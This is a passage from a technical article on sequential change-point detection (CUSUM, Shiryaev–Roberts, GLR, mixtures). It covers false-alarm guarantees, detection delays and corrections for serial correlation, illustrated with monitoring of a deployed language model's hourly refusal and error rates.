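5. Since M is never later than T, steps 3 and 4 give E∞[T] ≥ e^b × P∞(T ≤ n) for every n. Now let n grow. If the alarm eventually comes with probability one, the right-hand side approaches e^b. If there is some chance that it never comes, the ARL is infinite. Either way, the ARL is at least e^b.

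The same argument shows that Shiryaev–Roberts with an alarm at Rₜ ≥ A has an ARL of at least A. In *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) put step 2 more compactly by saying that Rₜ − t is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. The cut-off at hour n in step 3 makes the argument rigorous, because the two expected values can differ when the stopping time has no upper limit. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) uses the same cut-off for a version of Shiryaev–Roberts that keeps only the most recent starting times. That statistic is never larger than the full sum, so it has the same guarantee.

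Line (★) is the only place where the proof uses the distribution of the data. If the hours are independent and f₀ is the true baseline, then Xₜ has density f₀ whatever came before, and

E∞[Lₜ | history] = ∫ (f₁(x)/f₀(x)) f₀(x) dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1.

Before a change, the likelihood ratio must have an expected value of one after every history, not just on average across histories. This holds when observations are independent and the baseline density f₀ is known, because each observation then has density f₀ whatever came before, and f₀ cancels in the expectation. It can fail when observations are correlated. If the refusal rate carries over half of each hour's excess into the next hour, the likelihood ratio exp(0.5Xₜ − 0.125) has an expected value of 1.6 after an hour at 2 standard deviations.

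(★) can also hold without independence. If the operator knows the conditional densities, the ratio f₁(Xₜ | history)/f₀(Xₜ | history) has expected value one by the same cancellation. Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM built from these ratios. For the refusal rate with the carry-over, the denominator would be a normal density with mean 0.5Xₜ₋₁ and variance 0.75. If the expected value is less than one, the equality in step 3 becomes E∞[R*] ≤ E∞[M], and the rest of the proof still works. E-detectors build on this inequality.

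The bound is safe but quite loose for CUSUM. For a shift of half a standard deviation and an ARL of 1,000 hours, Moustakides and colleagues found that e^b needs to be only 73, whereas the bound gives 1,000. Setting e^b to 1,000 raises the ARL to about 14,000 hours and delays detection of the shift by roughly 21 hours. Most of the looseness comes from step 4, which replaces the largest product with the sum of all of them. Shiryaev–Roberts uses the sum itself, and its threshold for the same ARL is 748. The remaining gap between 748 and 1,000 arises because the statistic usually overshoots its threshold.

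### How long detection takes

After the change, the log-likelihood ratio has a positive average,

I = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx,

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or the evidence of the change that an average observation provides. Since CUSUM has to climb to b = log(ARL) and gains about I per hour, its delay is about log(ARL)/I, which matches the lower bound for large ARLs. For a normally distributed metric I is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

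Before the change, the log-likelihood ratio has a negative average, which keeps CUSUM near zero. The size of this average is the divergence with f₀ and f₁ exchanged. The two divergences are equal when only the mean of a normal distribution shifts, but not in general. For example, when the chance of a refusal rises from 4% to 6%, the log-likelihood ratio per request averages −0.0040 before the change and 0.0045 after it. At 2,000 requests an hour, an ARL of 10,000 hours is 20 million requests, whose natural logarithm is 16.8. If the requests were independent, detection would take about 16.8/0.0045, or 3,700 requests, which is just under two hours.

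The formula is good at predicting how the delay changes with the ARL. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it predicts that raising the ARL from 1,000 to 10,000 hours adds 18.4 hours to the delay, and Moustakides and colleagues calculated an increase from 30.6 to 48.6. But it overestimates the delay itself, giving 74 hours rather than 48.6 for an ARL of 10,000, mainly because the threshold CUSUM needs is well below log(ARL). The formula is useless for very small shifts. For a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, it gives 184,000 hours, whereas CUSUM raises an alarm after about 5,600. Even so, CUSUM hardly detects such a shift, since the same monitor raises a false alarm after 10,000 hours on average.

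### Which procedure is faster

CUSUM was invented as a practical tool, and its theory came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, defined the worst-case delay now named after him and proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal for it. As the required ARL grows, the ratio between CUSUM's delay and the smallest possible delay approaches one. This result doesn't establish how well CUSUM does at a particular ARL, such as 1,000. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, meaning that no procedure with the same ARL has a smaller Lorden delay, whatever the ARL is. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave a second proof by constructing a random mechanism for the change-point under which CUSUM is the best Bayesian strategy.

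These theorems assume independent observations and known densities f₀ and f₁. They also concern the worst case, which for both procedures is a change in the first hour of monitoring, when the statistic is still at its starting value. A company that monitors a model for years may care more about changes that come late. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal in average delay for a change in the distant future, if the operator restarts the monitor after every false alarm.

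Halme and Koivunen compared the procedures by simulation, with a mean shift from 0 to 0.5, normal noise and an ARL of 1,000. All of them were slowest when the change came at the start, and CUSUM had the shortest delay there. For later changes, Shiryaev–Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's Bayesian test were faster than CUSUM. The Bayesian versions assumed a chance of change of 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000 at each step. Moustakides and colleagues calculated how much the choice of procedure affects the delay. The delays below are in hours, again with an ARL of 1,000.

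| Shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM, change at the start | Shiryaev–Roberts, change at the start | CUSUM, distant change | Shiryaev–Roberts, distant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 30.6 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| 1.0 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

For a shift of 0.5, CUSUM is 3.5 hours faster if the shift occurs at the start of monitoring, and Shiryaev–Roberts is 0.6 hours faster if it occurs later. The difference is large only for small shifts, so the choice between the two matters little for most metrics.

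Much of Shiryaev–Roberts' disadvantage comes from starting at zero. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe a variant that starts from a carefully chosen positive value. Under Pollak's measure of delay, the difference between this variant's delay and the best possible delay shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. As of 2011, nobody had found the exactly optimal procedure for Pollak's measure in general.

### When the size of the change is unknown

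The operator usually knows the baseline much better than the post-change density f₁. A wrong guess for f₁ lengthens the detection delay but does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, because the calculation that establishes (★) only requires f₁ to be a probability density.

Suppose the company designs a CUSUM for a shift of 0.5, with k = 0.25 and h = 13.1, which gives an ARL of 10,000 hours. If the true shift is μ, the statistic gains μ − 0.25 per hour on average. According to a standard approximation by David Siegmund, this monitor takes about 18 hours to detect a shift of 1, compared with 15 for a monitor designed for that shift. For a shift of 0.2, it takes about 350 hours, compared with about 215, because the average gain is negative even after the change and the monitor raises an alarm only after a chance run of high values. The delay grows much more when the shift is smaller than expected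 than when it is larger, so it makes sense to design for the smallest shift that matters.

The generalised likelihood-ratio (GLR) method avoids guessing by choosing the best-fitting shift for each starting time. For a normally distributed metric, that shift is the average of the values since the starting time, and the statistic is

Gₜ = max over s ≤ t of (Xₛ + … + Xₜ)² / (2(t − s + 1)).

In the worked series, the seven values from hour 6 to hour 12 add up to 9.4, so G₁₂ = 9.4²/14 = 6.3. The log-scale CUSUM reached only 5.9 because it was designed for a shift of 1, while the values averaged 1.34. Xie and colleagues note that GLR generally has no recursive formula, so the monitor has to recheck past starting times every hour. Practical versions use only a window of recent starting times.

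GLR also loses the e^b guarantee. After a single observation, the largest possible likelihood ratio is exp(X²/2), which has an infinite expected value when X is standard normal. Condition (★) fails because GLR fits f₁ to the same observation it then scores. The operator has to set the threshold by simulation or an approximation, and both depend on an accurate model of the baseline data.

A mixture averages over possible shifts instead of choosing one. The operator assigns a weight to each shift before monitoring starts. For each starting time, the weighted average of the shifts' likelihood-ratio products then replaces the single product. An average of quantities with expected value one also has expected value one, so the proof still holds. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (2017) uses this property for a mixture of Shiryaev–Roberts type, but its proof uses Doob's inequality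 and guarantees an ARL of only e^b/2. Applying step 3 to the mixture guarantees the full e^b.

A mixture over a continuous range of shifts usually has no recursion either, but a mixture over a few fixed shifts does. For example, the company could run four Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, for shifts of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and raise an alarm when their average reaches A. The ARL is then at least A. If the true shift is 0.5, the average reaches A no later than the statistic for that shift reaches 4A, so averaging adds at most about (log 4)/0.125, or 11 hours, to the delay. For a shift of 1, it adds less than 3 hours.

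Another option is to estimate the shift from earlier hours only and use the estimate to score the next value. Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026) prove in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* that the ARL is at least e^b for any such method, however bad the estimate, provided that the observations are independent and the baseline is known. Unlike GLR, this method fixes f₁ before the new value arrives, which is all that (★) requires. It also has a CUSUM recursion. However, the operator must choose how many past hours to use. A short window gives a noisy estimate, while a long one still contains mostly baseline data just after the change.

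Halme and colleagues deal with this by combining windows of 2, 4, 8 and more observations, giving more weight to those that have recently predicted best. They also recommend a full predictive distribution, which allows for error in the estimated mean. With a window of four values, for example, its variance is 1.25 instead of 1. In simulations with 5 and with 100 independent metrics, at every ARL they tried, a version that adapted how quickly the weights could change had shorter delays than separate monitors for each window length.

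No method can fully avoid the extra delay that comes from not knowing what the change looks like. According to a lower bound that Halme and Koivunen cite for a common class of distributions, K unknown parameters raise the numerator of the delay formula from log(ARL) to about log(ARL) + (K/2) log log(ARL), apart from a constant. With an ARL of 10,000, the added term is 1.1 for one metric, compared with a main term of 9.2. If each of the company's 40 metrics can shift by its own unknown amount, the added term is 44. These figures are rough because they leave out the constant, but most of the delay may then come from not knowing the shifts.

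## What serial correlation does to one CUSUM

CUSUM's guarantee depends on condition (★). Positive serial correlation breaks this condition, and the ARL can then fall far below e^b. The size of the drop depends mainly on the long-run variance, which enters the ARL through an exponent, so even moderate correlation shortens the ARL a lot.

### The autoregressive model

The earlier model of the refusal rate, in which half of each hour's excess carries over, is a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). For a standardised metric, its general form is

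Xₜ = φXₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) εₜ,

where φ lies between −1 and 1 and the εₜ are independent standard normal values. The square root keeps the variance of Xₜ at 1. The correlation between hours j apart is φʲ. The long-run variance is therefore

V = 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = 1 + 2φ/(1 − φ) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

Because the metric has variance 1, V is also the long-run variance ratio, which is the variance of a long sum divided by the variance it would have if the hourly values were independent. V is 1.22 for φ = 0.1, 1.86 for φ = 0.3, 3 for φ = 0.5 and 0.54 for φ = −0.3.

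### Why the damage is in the exponent

The tabular CUSUM raises an alarm when, for some n, the last n values add up to at least h + kn. Before a change, the sum of n values has mean 0 and variance of about nV, so the threshold is z = (h + kn)/√(nV) standard deviations away. The chance that a normal variable exceeds a large z shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), which here is

exp(−(h + kn)²/(2nV)).

False alarms mostly come from the n that makes this largest, n = h/k. Substituting gives exp(−2kh/V). Since k = δ/2 and h = b/δ, the product 2kh is b. The chance of a false alarm in a given hour is therefore of order e^(−b/V), and the ARL changes from order e^b to order e^(b/V).

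With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the typical false alarm comes from ten consecutive hours that average one standard deviation above baseline, so their standardized deviations sum to 10. If the hours are independent, this sum has a standard deviation of 3.2 and reaches 10 with probability 0.08%. With φ = 0.5, the sum has a standard deviation of 5.1 and the probability is 2.5%, about 32 times as high.

To leading order, a monitor designed for an ARL of A has an actual ARL of A^(1/V), so the proportional shortfall grows with A. With φ = 0.5, a target ARL of 1,000 shrinks by a factor of 100 and one of 1,000,000 by a factor of 10,000. These factors are too pessimistic for moderate thresholds because the approximation omits everything outside the exponent.

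### An approximation for the ARL

In the mid-1970s, M. Bagshaw and R. A. Johnson worked out what multiplies the exponential. Byrd (1980), in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, sets out their argument. If the dependence fades fast enough and V is finite and positive, the running sum of many observations behaves like a Wiener process, a continuous random path whose movements over separate time intervals are independent and normal. All that survives of the correlation is V, the variance the path gains per hour. CUSUM's floor at zero acts as a barrier that reflects the path, and the threshold h as a barrier that ends it. Before a change, the path drifts downwards by k per hour, and its expected time to reach h is

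ARL ≈ (V/2k²) × (e^(2kh/V) − 1 − 2kh/V).

Byrd reports a derivation of the 1974 version that covers the whole ARMA family, in which each value depends on several earlier values and noise terms. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the 1974 version as a formula for AR(1) data only.

The formula is inaccurate even for independent data. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, it gives an ARL of 285 hours, whereas the calculations by Moustakides and colleagues imply about 930. The error arises because the formula treats the sum as a continuous path that stops exactly at the threshold, when the sum is actually updated hourly and jumps past it. Siegmund's approximation corrects for this by replacing h with h + 1.166, where 1.166 is twice the average overshoot of a random walk with standard normal steps. The correction extends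 to correlated data if we treat the sum as a random walk whose independent steps have standard deviation √V. The overshoot is then proportional to √V, so h becomes h + 1.166√V.

For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the arithmetic is:

- φ = 0: the adjusted threshold is 6.17 and the exponent is 6.17/1 = 6.17. The ARL is 2 × (476.3 − 1 − 6.17), or about 940 hours.
- φ = 0.3: the adjusted threshold is 5 + 1.166 × 1.363 = 6.59 and the exponent is 6.59/1.857 = 3.55. The ARL is 3.71 × (34.7 − 1 − 3.55), or about 110 hours.
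- φ = 0.5: the adjusted threshold is 5 + 1.166 × 1.732 = 7.02 and the exponent is 7.02/3 = 2.34. The ARL is 6 × (10.4 − 1 − 2.34), or about 40 hours.

These approximations are probably too low for correlated data at such a low threshold. The formula assumes that a sum of n hours has variance nV, but over short stretches the correlation has not yet had its full effect. With φ = 0.5, the variance of a five-hour sum is 11.1, not 15. The correction for overshoot also doesn't account for the metric's tendency to be high at the alarm. The last column below gives a rougher but better-founded estimate, which uses the exact variance of each sum and the likely value of the metric at the alarm. For independent data it gives about 900 hours, close to the correct 930.

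| φ | V | Exponent | ARL, generalised Siegmund | ARL, finer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.17 | 940 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 5.15 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 3.55 | 110 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.34 | 40 | 110 |

Whichever column is closer to the truth, the company's CUSUM on the refusal rate produces somewhere between 6 and 17 false alarms a month when φ is 0.5, although it was designed to produce less than one.

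Setting the threshold from the proof instead of from tables does not help, because correlation can push the true ARL below the guaranteed value. For a guaranteed ARL of 10,000 hours, b is 9.2, and h is also 9.2 when k = 0.5. If the hours are independent, the true ARL is about 64,000 hours. With φ = 0.3, the generalised formula gives about 1,200 hours and the finer estimate gives 2,100. With φ = 0.5, they give about 225 and 500 hours.

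### Where the approximation stops working

For normally distributed AR(1) data, the exponent b/V is exact in the limit of high thresholds. The multiplying factor is less accurate, and its error grows as the correlation gets stronger. With φ = 0.9, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the generalised formula gives an ARL of about 6 hours. For the CUSUM to climb from 0 to 5 in six hours, the metric would have to average at least 1.33. That happens in only about 7% of six-hour stretches, so the true ARL must be much longer.

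When the data are not normal, V may not be enough to determine the exponent either, since the variance understates the effect of rare large values. The approach also assumes that the dependence fades in much less time than a typical run-up to a false alarm takes. If a large client changes the traffic for three weeks, a monitor that reacts to ten-hour runs will in effect have the wrong baseline for that whole period, and no value of V describes that well.

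### What the classical studies found

Bagshaw and Johnson studied first-order autoregressive and first-order moving-average data and concluded that CUSUM "is not robust" to this kind of dependence, as *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process* reports. They also found that, for a given ARL, the best reference value k is halfway between the old mean and the new one, as it is for independent data. In their approximation, correlation changes the threshold an operator needs but not the reference value.

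*The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) took a different approach, using a variant of CUSUM called the cumulative score chart. It modeled the chart's statistic as a random walk with correlated steps between a reflecting and an absorbing barrier. The resulting formula for AR(1) data agreed well with simulations, and the ARL again fell as positive correlation rose.

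VanBrackle and Reynolds, in *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997), added independent random error to the AR(1) process and calculated ARLs numerically instead of relying on a limit. They too found that correlation can have a significant effect. Their model suits the hourly refusal rate better than a pure AR(1), because a rate based on 2,000 requests contains sampling error that doesn't carry over to the next hour.

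The added error makes the correlation between neighbouring hours a poor guide to V. If a slowly varying component with φ = 0.8 makes up half of the metric's variance and independent error the other half, the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.4 and V is 1 + 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5. A pure AR(1) series with the same correlation between neighbouring hours has a V of 2.3. A first-order moving average with that correlation has a V of 1.8, because its correlation is zero beyond a lag of one hour.

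The most useful numbers for a language model's logs are for yes-or-no data. *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* (Mousavi and Reynolds, 2008) studies a stream of 0s and 1s in which the chance of a 1 depends on the previous value. One of its monitors is designed to detect a rise in the share of 1s from 1% to 2.5%, which could be the share of answers with an error flag. The monitor's threshold b is about 4.9 on the logarithmic scale. The table compares the paper's ARLs, counted in single observations, with those predicted from the exponent alone.

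| Correlation between neighbours | ARL | Share of the independent ARL | Share predicted by e^(b/V − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,249 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 18,465 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 12,661 | 43% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 4,427 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2,271 | 8% | 4% |

The exponent works well up to a correlation of 0.1, even though the data are very far from normal. At higher correlations it overstates how much the ARL falls, as it does for the hourly metric. At 2,000 requests an hour, a correlation of 0.1 cuts this monitor's ARL from 14.6 hours to 6.3.

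### Negative correlation

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If an unusually high hour tends to precede a low one, deviations tend to cancel, so long sums vary less than under independence and V is below 1. With φ = −0.3, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the generalised formula gives an ARL of about 57,000 hours. The formula exaggerates the effect, as it does for positive correlation, and the finer estimate is between 10,000 and 25,000 hours. By either estimate, the operator gets far fewer false alarms than planned.

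Negative serial correlation slows the detection of small shifts. When the new mean equals k, the running total has no upward drift, and only chance fluctuations carry it to the threshold. The expected delay in the Wiener approximation is then h²/V. With the correction for overshoot, a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 38 hours to detect if the hours are independent and about 64 if φ is −0.3. The second figure is probably too high, but the delay does get longer. For a shift of a full standard deviation, the delay hardly changes, because upward drift carries the total to the threshold.

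An operator can create an extreme case by accident if the dashboard sends the monitor the hourly change in the refusal rate instead of the rate itself. If the hourly rates are independent, neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5, and V is exactly 0 because the changes add up to the last rate minus the first, however many there are. A lasting rise in the refusal rate appears in this series as a single high value, whose effect on a CUSUM with k > 0 soon disappears.

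### Can an operator ignore mild correlation?

A correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring hours roughly halves a CUSUM's ARL of 940 hours. Many operators would treat data with so little correlation as near enough to independent, which is reasonable for estimating an average, since the standard error grows by only about 11%. The shorter ARL may be tolerable if an alarm only prompts an engineer to look at a chart, but not if it withdraws the model automatically.

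V can also be large even when the correlation between neighbouring entries is low. In a busy log, hundreds of requests from other people separate the requests of one conversation, so neighbouring entries are almost uncorrelated. This interleaving moves the covariances to longer lags but doesn't reduce their sum. In the earlier example of three-answer conversations, V stays at 1.6 however many other conversations come in between.

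Wardell, Moskowitz and Plante (1992) support the relaxed view in *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation*. They compared several charts on ARMA(1,1) data, including the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which tracks an average that gives more weight to recent values. They found the EWMA chart's ability to detect shifts in the mean "quite robust" to correlation. For shifts above two standard deviations, they mostly preferred charts that monitor the residuals, meaning forecast errors.

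This finding is about detection, and the same chart can detect shifts reliably but still raise far too many false alarms. For example, an EWMA might give each new value a weight of 0.2 and have limits three standard deviations from the mean, calculated as if the data were independent. If φ is 0.5, the variance of the weighted average is (1 + 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 2.3 times the value for independent data. The limits are then less than two true standard deviations from the mean, so the average falls outside them in about 5% of hours instead of 0.27%.

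After a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM total with k = 0.5 rises by 0.5 per hour on average, whatever φ is, and takes about ten hours to reach the threshold h = 5. The generalised formula gives a delay of 10.3 hours for independent data and 8.6 for φ = 0.5, while the ARL falls from 940 hours to 40. An operator who tested the monitor only by injecting faults would miss this increase in false alarms, which also makes the two delays an unfair comparison. To bring the ARL back to 940 hours with φ = 0.5, the operator would have to raise h from 5 to between 11 and 13, which more than doubles the delay.

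Serial correlation harms a CUSUM because the CUSUM accumulates values. A Shewhart chart, by contrast, tests each value separately. Schmid (1995), in *On the run length of a Shewhart chart for correlated data*, proved that if the limits use the metric's true standard deviation, correlation in normally distributed data never shortens a Shewhart chart's ARL and usually lengthens it. Values fall outside the limits just as often as they would without correlation, but they tend to cluster, so the average wait for the first one is longer.

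This seems to contradict earlier work by Maragah and Woodall. *New Control Charts for Monitoring Univariate Autocorrelated Processes and High-Dimensional Profiles* (Lee, 2011) reports that they found more false alarms on retrospective Shewhart charts when neighbouring values were positively correlated. The likely explanation is that quality engineers often estimate the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring values, which positive correlation makes smaller. With φ = 0.5, this estimate comes out at 0.71 instead of 1, so limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean are only 2.1 away. Using the right standard deviation solves this problem for the Shewhart chart but not for CUSUM, because the ARLs of 110 and 40 hours already assume that the operator knows the metric's standard deviation exactly.

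## Corrections for serial correlation and their costs

An operator who knows that the hourly refusal rate is serially correlated can remove the correlation before running a CUSUM, or leave it in and raise the threshold. Either approach can restore the target ARL, and for small shifts both lengthen the detection delay by about the same factor. They require different knowledge of the baseline, so they fail in different ways.

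### Charting prediction errors

In 1988 Layth Alwan and Harry Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model to the baseline and monitoring its one-step prediction errors, or residuals. Wardell, in *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, later derived the run-length distribution of their chart for any autoregressive model. In the AR(1) model, the best forecast of Xₜ is φXₜ₋₁, and the standardised prediction error is

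eₜ = (Xₜ − φXₜ₋₁)/√(1 − φ²).

If the model is right, these errors are independent and standard normal before a change, so the usual thresholds for independent data apply.

The drawback appears after a change. Suppose the mean refusal rate rises by δ and stays there. In the first hour, the forecast still relies on a value from before the change, so the whole rise ends up in the prediction error. From the next hour on, the forecast already includes φδ of the rise, and only (1 − φ)δ is left. In standardised units, the mean error is δ/√(1 − φ²) in the first hour and

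δ(1 − φ)/√(1 − φ²) = δ√((1 − φ)/(1 + φ))

in every later hour. With δ = 1 and φ = 0.5, that is 1.15 once and 0.58 from then on.

The delay is about log(ARL)/I, where I is half the square of the standardised shift. The value of I therefore falls from δ²/2 to (δ²/2) × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), and the delay grows by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3 when φ is 0.5. With that φ, a shift of half a standard deviation and an ARL of 10,000 hours, the formula gives a delay of 221 hours instead of 74. Siegmund's approximation, which is more accurate at this ARL, gives an increase from 49 hours to 121, or a factor of 2.5.

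When the correlation is strong, detection depends heavily on the first prediction error after a shift. With φ = 0.95, a shift of two standard deviations produces one error of 6.4 and then errors that average 0.32. A monitor that misses the first error may take a long time to detect the shift. Larsen and colleagues built a chart that searches a moving window of up to 100 prediction errors for this pattern of one full-size error followed by smaller ones. They compared it with a CUSUM on the same errors in simulations with an ARL of 370, values of φ from −0.95 to 0.95, and shifts of up to two standard deviations. Both charts used the true model parameters, which no operator has. The CUSUM's delays grew steadily with φ. With both charts at their best settings, the median ratio of the CUSUM's delay to the window chart's was 0.96, so in a typical case the choice made little difference. For positive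 φ, the CUSUM was generally faster for shifts below one standard deviation and the window chart for larger ones. In the most extreme case, the CUSUM took 34 times as long as the window chart.

### Getting the e^b bound back

A CUSUM built on the correct conditional densities satisfies condition (★) and so keeps its e^b bound. For AR(1) data, the prediction errors make the necessary likelihood ratios easy to write down. Let a = δ/√(1 − φ²) be the shift in the first error and c = (1 − φ)a the shift in later ones, and define

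Fₜ = exp(a eₜ − a²/2) and Lₜ = exp(c eₜ − c²/2).

Fₜ is the likelihood ratio for a change that begins in hour t, and Lₜ is the ratio for a change that began earlier. Before a change, eₜ is standard normal given any history, so both ratios have conditional expected value one, as (★) requires.

The recursions need one small modification, because a new starting time enters with Fₜ instead of Lₜ:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁Lₜ + Fₜ and Wₜ = max(Wₜ₋₁ + log Lₜ, log Fₜ).

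Given the history, the expected value of Rₜ is Rₜ₋₁ + 1, as it is for independent data. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so raising an alarm when Wₜ ≥ b gives an ARL of at least e^b.

This argument is not specific to AR(1). Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, point out that the joint density of any dependent series is a product of conditional densities, so its log-likelihood ratio is still a sum with one term per observation. *Quickest Change Detection in Autoregressive Models* (2023) proves the same bound for a simplified statistic that takes less computation than the exact likelihood ratio.

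The longer delay comes from the data rather than this particular method, because a correlated series contains less evidence per hour about its mean. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, conclude that for AR(1) data both procedures, when built on conditional ratios, approach the smallest possible delay of log(ARL)/I as the ARL grows.

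The size of the reduction depends on how the change enters the process. *Minimax Optimality of CUSUM for an Autoregressive Model* (Knoth and Frisén, 2011) distinguishes changes to the distribution conditional on earlier observations from changes to the unconditional distribution. If a new judge version grades every answer more harshly by a fixed amount, the whole shift arrives at once, as in the derivation above. If the model starts refusing more fresh requests and the refused users retry, the rate climbs over several hours towards its new level. Each hour then gets the same extra push, which appears in full in every prediction error. Polunchenko and Raghavan note that correlation is irrelevant to detecting such a push, but a push that eventually raises the rate by δ is only (1 − φ)δ per hour. The operator therefore gets the same small errors as after a sudden shift, without the large first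 one. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* makes the related point that whether a chart of the raw observations works well depends on how the process's inertia acts on the disturbance.

### When the time-series model is wrong

Condition (★) refers to the true conditional distribution, so the bound may not hold if the model's distribution is wrong. For example, the earlier series with a V of 5, which mixes a slow component with independent sampling error, has a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring hours. An operator who assumes an AR(1) model will therefore estimate φ as 0.4, and the long-run variance of the prediction errors will still be 0.6² × 5/0.84 = 2.1 times their ordinary variance. For a CUSUM on these errors with k = 0.5 and a guaranteed ARL of 10,000 hours, the generalised Siegmund formula gives an actual ARL of about 670 hours. The formula tends to underestimate the ARL, but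 not by the factor of 15 needed to reach 10,000.

Assuming the wrong distribution can also make the ARL shorter than intended. Lee tested a CUSUM tuned to an ARL of 10,000 for a time-series model with normal noise. The ARL was 10,001 on data from that model, but 6,450 on a series with similar correlations and exponentially distributed values.

The order of the model, the number of past values in the forecast, also has to be estimated from the data. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, extended the GLR method to autoregressive noise of any order and tested it with deliberately wrong orders. Setting the order too low harmed performance considerably more than setting it too high, which did little harm, so an operator in doubt should include more past values. With strong correlation and a short reference period, their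 detector was slower than a GLR detector that accounted for the correlation only by raising its threshold. With a longer reference period, it was faster than both that detector and one that ran ordinary GLR on the prediction errors.

A model of the serial correlation that was correct in the reference period can also become wrong later. *Using Transcripts for Nonparametric Monitoring of Serial Dependence* (2026) argues that the assumed dependence needs separate monitoring, and develops charts for this that make no assumption about the data's distribution. Such a chart would check that prediction errors remain uncorrelated.

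### Raising the threshold by the long-run variance

In 2007, Seong-Hee Kim and co-authors proposed a CUSUM that adjusts the threshold instead of transforming the data. They put the long-run variance V and the target ARL into the generalised Siegmund formula and solve for the threshold h. With k = 0.25 and an ARL of 10,000 hours, h is 13.1 for independent data and 34.3 for φ = 0.5. The delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation rises from 49 hours to 121.

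These are the same figures as for the prediction errors, because the sum of Xₜ − φXₜ₋₁ over a long stretch is almost exactly (1 − φ) times the sum of Xₜ. The two CUSUMs are therefore nearly the same statistic on different scales. They differ mainly for large shifts, where the first prediction error matters. Kim's chart is attractive because it needs one number, V, instead of a whole model.

Lee simulated this chart on AR(1) data, with k = 0.1, the exact value of V, and a target ARL of 10,000 for increases and decreases together. When φ was 0.7 or 0.9, Lee first averaged the data in groups of three or seven. The delays below are measured in single observations.

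| φ | V | ARL | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 10,846 | 111 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 11,356 | 180 | 39 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 11,376 | 310 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11,668 | 755 | 167 |

The chart maintained its average run length (ARL) at every level of correlation, but the same statistic, designed for independent data and applied to such data, would have detected shifts much faster. At φ = 0.9, the chart would take a month to detect a shift of half a standard deviation in an hourly metric.

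V is hard to estimate. If the true value is 3 and the estimate is 20% too low, the formula implies an ARL of about 3,600 hours instead of 10,000. If it is 20% too high, the ARL is about 26,000 hours. Errors of this size are common. One of Lee's estimators, which uses overlapping stretches of the reference data, has a standard error of about 20% when the reference period is 20 times as long as one stretch.

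*Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* (Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2009) found that estimating V did not seriously degrade the chart's performance. One reason for caution is that the simulations in Lee's thesis used 10,000 reference observations, which is more than a year of data for an hourly metric. Another is that each run used a new reference period, and averaging over all the runs hides how the chart performs for operators whose reference period happens to give a poor estimate of V.

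With long memory, V has no finite value to estimate. If the correlation between values j hours apart is 0.3/√j, the covariances over one day give a V of about 6, those over a month give about 32, and the sum keeps growing without limit. An autoregressive model with a few past values has the same problem. Fan and colleagues leave longer-range dependence and seasonal patterns to future work.

A daily cycle can make the threshold too high or too low, depending on how V is estimated. For the earlier metric whose variance is half 24-hour wave and half independent noise, an AR(1) fit gives φ = 0.48 and V = 2.8. The noise alone has a V of only 0.5, so the threshold is far higher than it would need to be without the cycle. Estimating V from daily totals gives 0.5, because the wave cancels over a full day. For k = 0.25 the threshold is then 7.0, but the wave alone pushes the CUSUM up by 4.9 every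 afternoon, so a false alarm is likely within a week. Subtracting the usual value for each hour of the day avoids both errors, so operators should do this before estimating the correlation.

### Averaging over batches

Averages over separate batches of hours are less correlated than hourly values. With φ = 0.5, neighbouring hourly values have a correlation of 0.5, neighbouring eight-hour averages 0.10, and neighbouring daily averages 0.03. A chart by George Runger and Thomas Willemain uses batches just long enough to bring the correlation down to 0.10 and tests each average on its own.

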